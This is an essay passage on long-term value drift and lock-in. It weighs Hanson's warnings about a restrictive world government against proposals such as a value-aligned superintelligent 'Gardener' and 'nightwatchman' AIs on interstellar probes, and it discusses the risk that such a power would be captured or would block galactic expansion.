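Hanson predicted in *Regulating Infinity* (2014) that people would want governments to stop values from changing. As people live longer, more generations will be alive at once, and their values will differ more. Faster economic change will probably make values change faster, and new technology may make minds easier to alter. Older people would then see far more of what they dislike before they die, and would have less power to resist it. Hanson compares the most ambitious response, rule by a superintelligent computer, to the totalitarian projects of the twentieth century. He doubts that we can yet coordinate well enough to control value change usefully, or that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

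The writer Scott Alexander argues the opposite in a passage that Hanson quotes. He says competition rewards anyone who gives up something valuable to win, so it gradually erodes art, love and everything else that doesn't help anyone win. He proposes installing a "Gardener", a superintelligence with human values that is strong enough to suppress all competitors. The emulations who sold off their own abilities to stay in business show why someone might want this. A Gardener would address both replacement and drift if it really had human values and its makers had chosen the right ones.

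A Gardener installed in 1700 might have protected slavery forever, since most people with power at the time accepted it. MacAskill is aware of this problem and describes a "lock-in paradox" in which we must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He would limit competition among states to preserve many values and leave room for moral progress. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to do this could itself make values converge and stay fixed, and that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk.

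The risk that such a power would be captured depends heavily on how long it would need to last. Suppose that a world government set up to protect reflection has a 1% chance in each century of falling to a ruler who makes his own values permanent. The chance of this happening is about 5% over 500 years and 63% over 10,000 years, and over a million years it is practically certain. The participant who described drift as misalignment thought it worth waiting much longer than ten years in the hope of learning to judge which changes in values are good, since civilisation might have a billion years ahead of it. That is a reasonable view of the time lost, but a very long pause would be safe only if the risk of capture in each century were tiny.

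This difficulty remains even when the people taking control have good intentions. Goldstein and Salib imagine a small group with excellent morals that could end democracy and steer society indefinitely. If the group succeeds, the world achieves half of the best possible value, but the chance of success is only 20%, so the plan's expected value is 10% of the best possible. A democracy that reliably achieved 45% would be far better. The figures are invented, and by the same reasoning someone who expected democracy to achieve only 5% should prefer the coup. But the example shows that the possibility of a better outcome isn't enough by itself to justify taking control.

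Hanson's greatest fear is that a government would stop humanity from leaving the solar system. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, he notes that the universe has perhaps 10²⁴ planets, but we see no sign of an advanced civilisation on any of them. Some obstacles must usually prevent dead matter from developing into a civilisation visible from far away. He calls the sum of these obstacles the great filter, and guesses that a substantial part of it still lies ahead of us. He thinks this part is mainly the risk of a stable and restrictive world government, because governments have become larger, more capable and more centralised, while the world's cultures have merged. He expects these trends to continue even if AIs come to dominate society.

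Such a government would have an understandable reason to forbid expansion. Settlers fifty light years away would wait at least a century for the answer to any question they sent home, so Earth could hardly supervise them. Their descendants might become arbitrarily strange and powerful and return to contest control of Earth. Anyone who wanted to prevent value drift for good would therefore have to prevent free settlement, or control every settlement from the start. Once technology had stopped advancing, the government wouldn't need to innovate, only to stay in charge and keep everyone at home. But keeping everyone at home would leave the galaxy empty, when it might have held countless societies.

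Some people want something close to this. The dialogue *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government* argues that if people settle other planets first, light-speed limits on communication will permanently divide humanity into competing factions. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI strong enough to overpower anyone in the colony the probe founds. This is meant to allow expansion without "galactic anarchy", in which nobody enforces laws between or within colonies. People might delay the probes until they had thought carefully about the AI's rules. The term "nightwatchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

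A nightwatchman that enforced only a few rules might let colonies' values drift freely, but it would still lock in those rules, and everyone would depend on the rules being right. Hanson considers a similar outcome, in which Earth permanently constrains its colonies so that they can neither threaten it nor develop freely. He thinks this unlikely because it would be so hard to do. A superintelligence on every probe would make it easier, but only if the nightwatchmen kept doing what they were built to do for millions of years, beyond the reach of anyone who could correct them.

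One reader of Hanson's forecast couldn't imagine why anybody would pay for a slow, dangerous voyage to another star. If nobody would, the stars might stay empty even without a ban. Another reader pointed out that Hanson expects life on Earth to recover from almost any disaster within the half billion years it has left. To block expansion for good, a government would have to stay in control for all that time, because any civilisation that followed its collapse could try again. Hanson also doubts that values can be kept stable, which is another reason a ban might not last, although a government could change its mind about nearly everything else and still forbid people to leave.

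Hanson thinks better methods of government might fix the cultural drift he warns about. The same methods could also help an entrenched world government block expansion, depending on the values directing them. He hopes for free settlement of the galaxy, where cultures would be varied and numerous enough for selection to work again. This would protect humanity's descendants against stagnation, but it wouldn't protect our values, since selection would favour whichever values spread best. A world government might protect our values better, if it kept the right ones and nobody captured it, but our descendants could then never correct anything we had got wrong.
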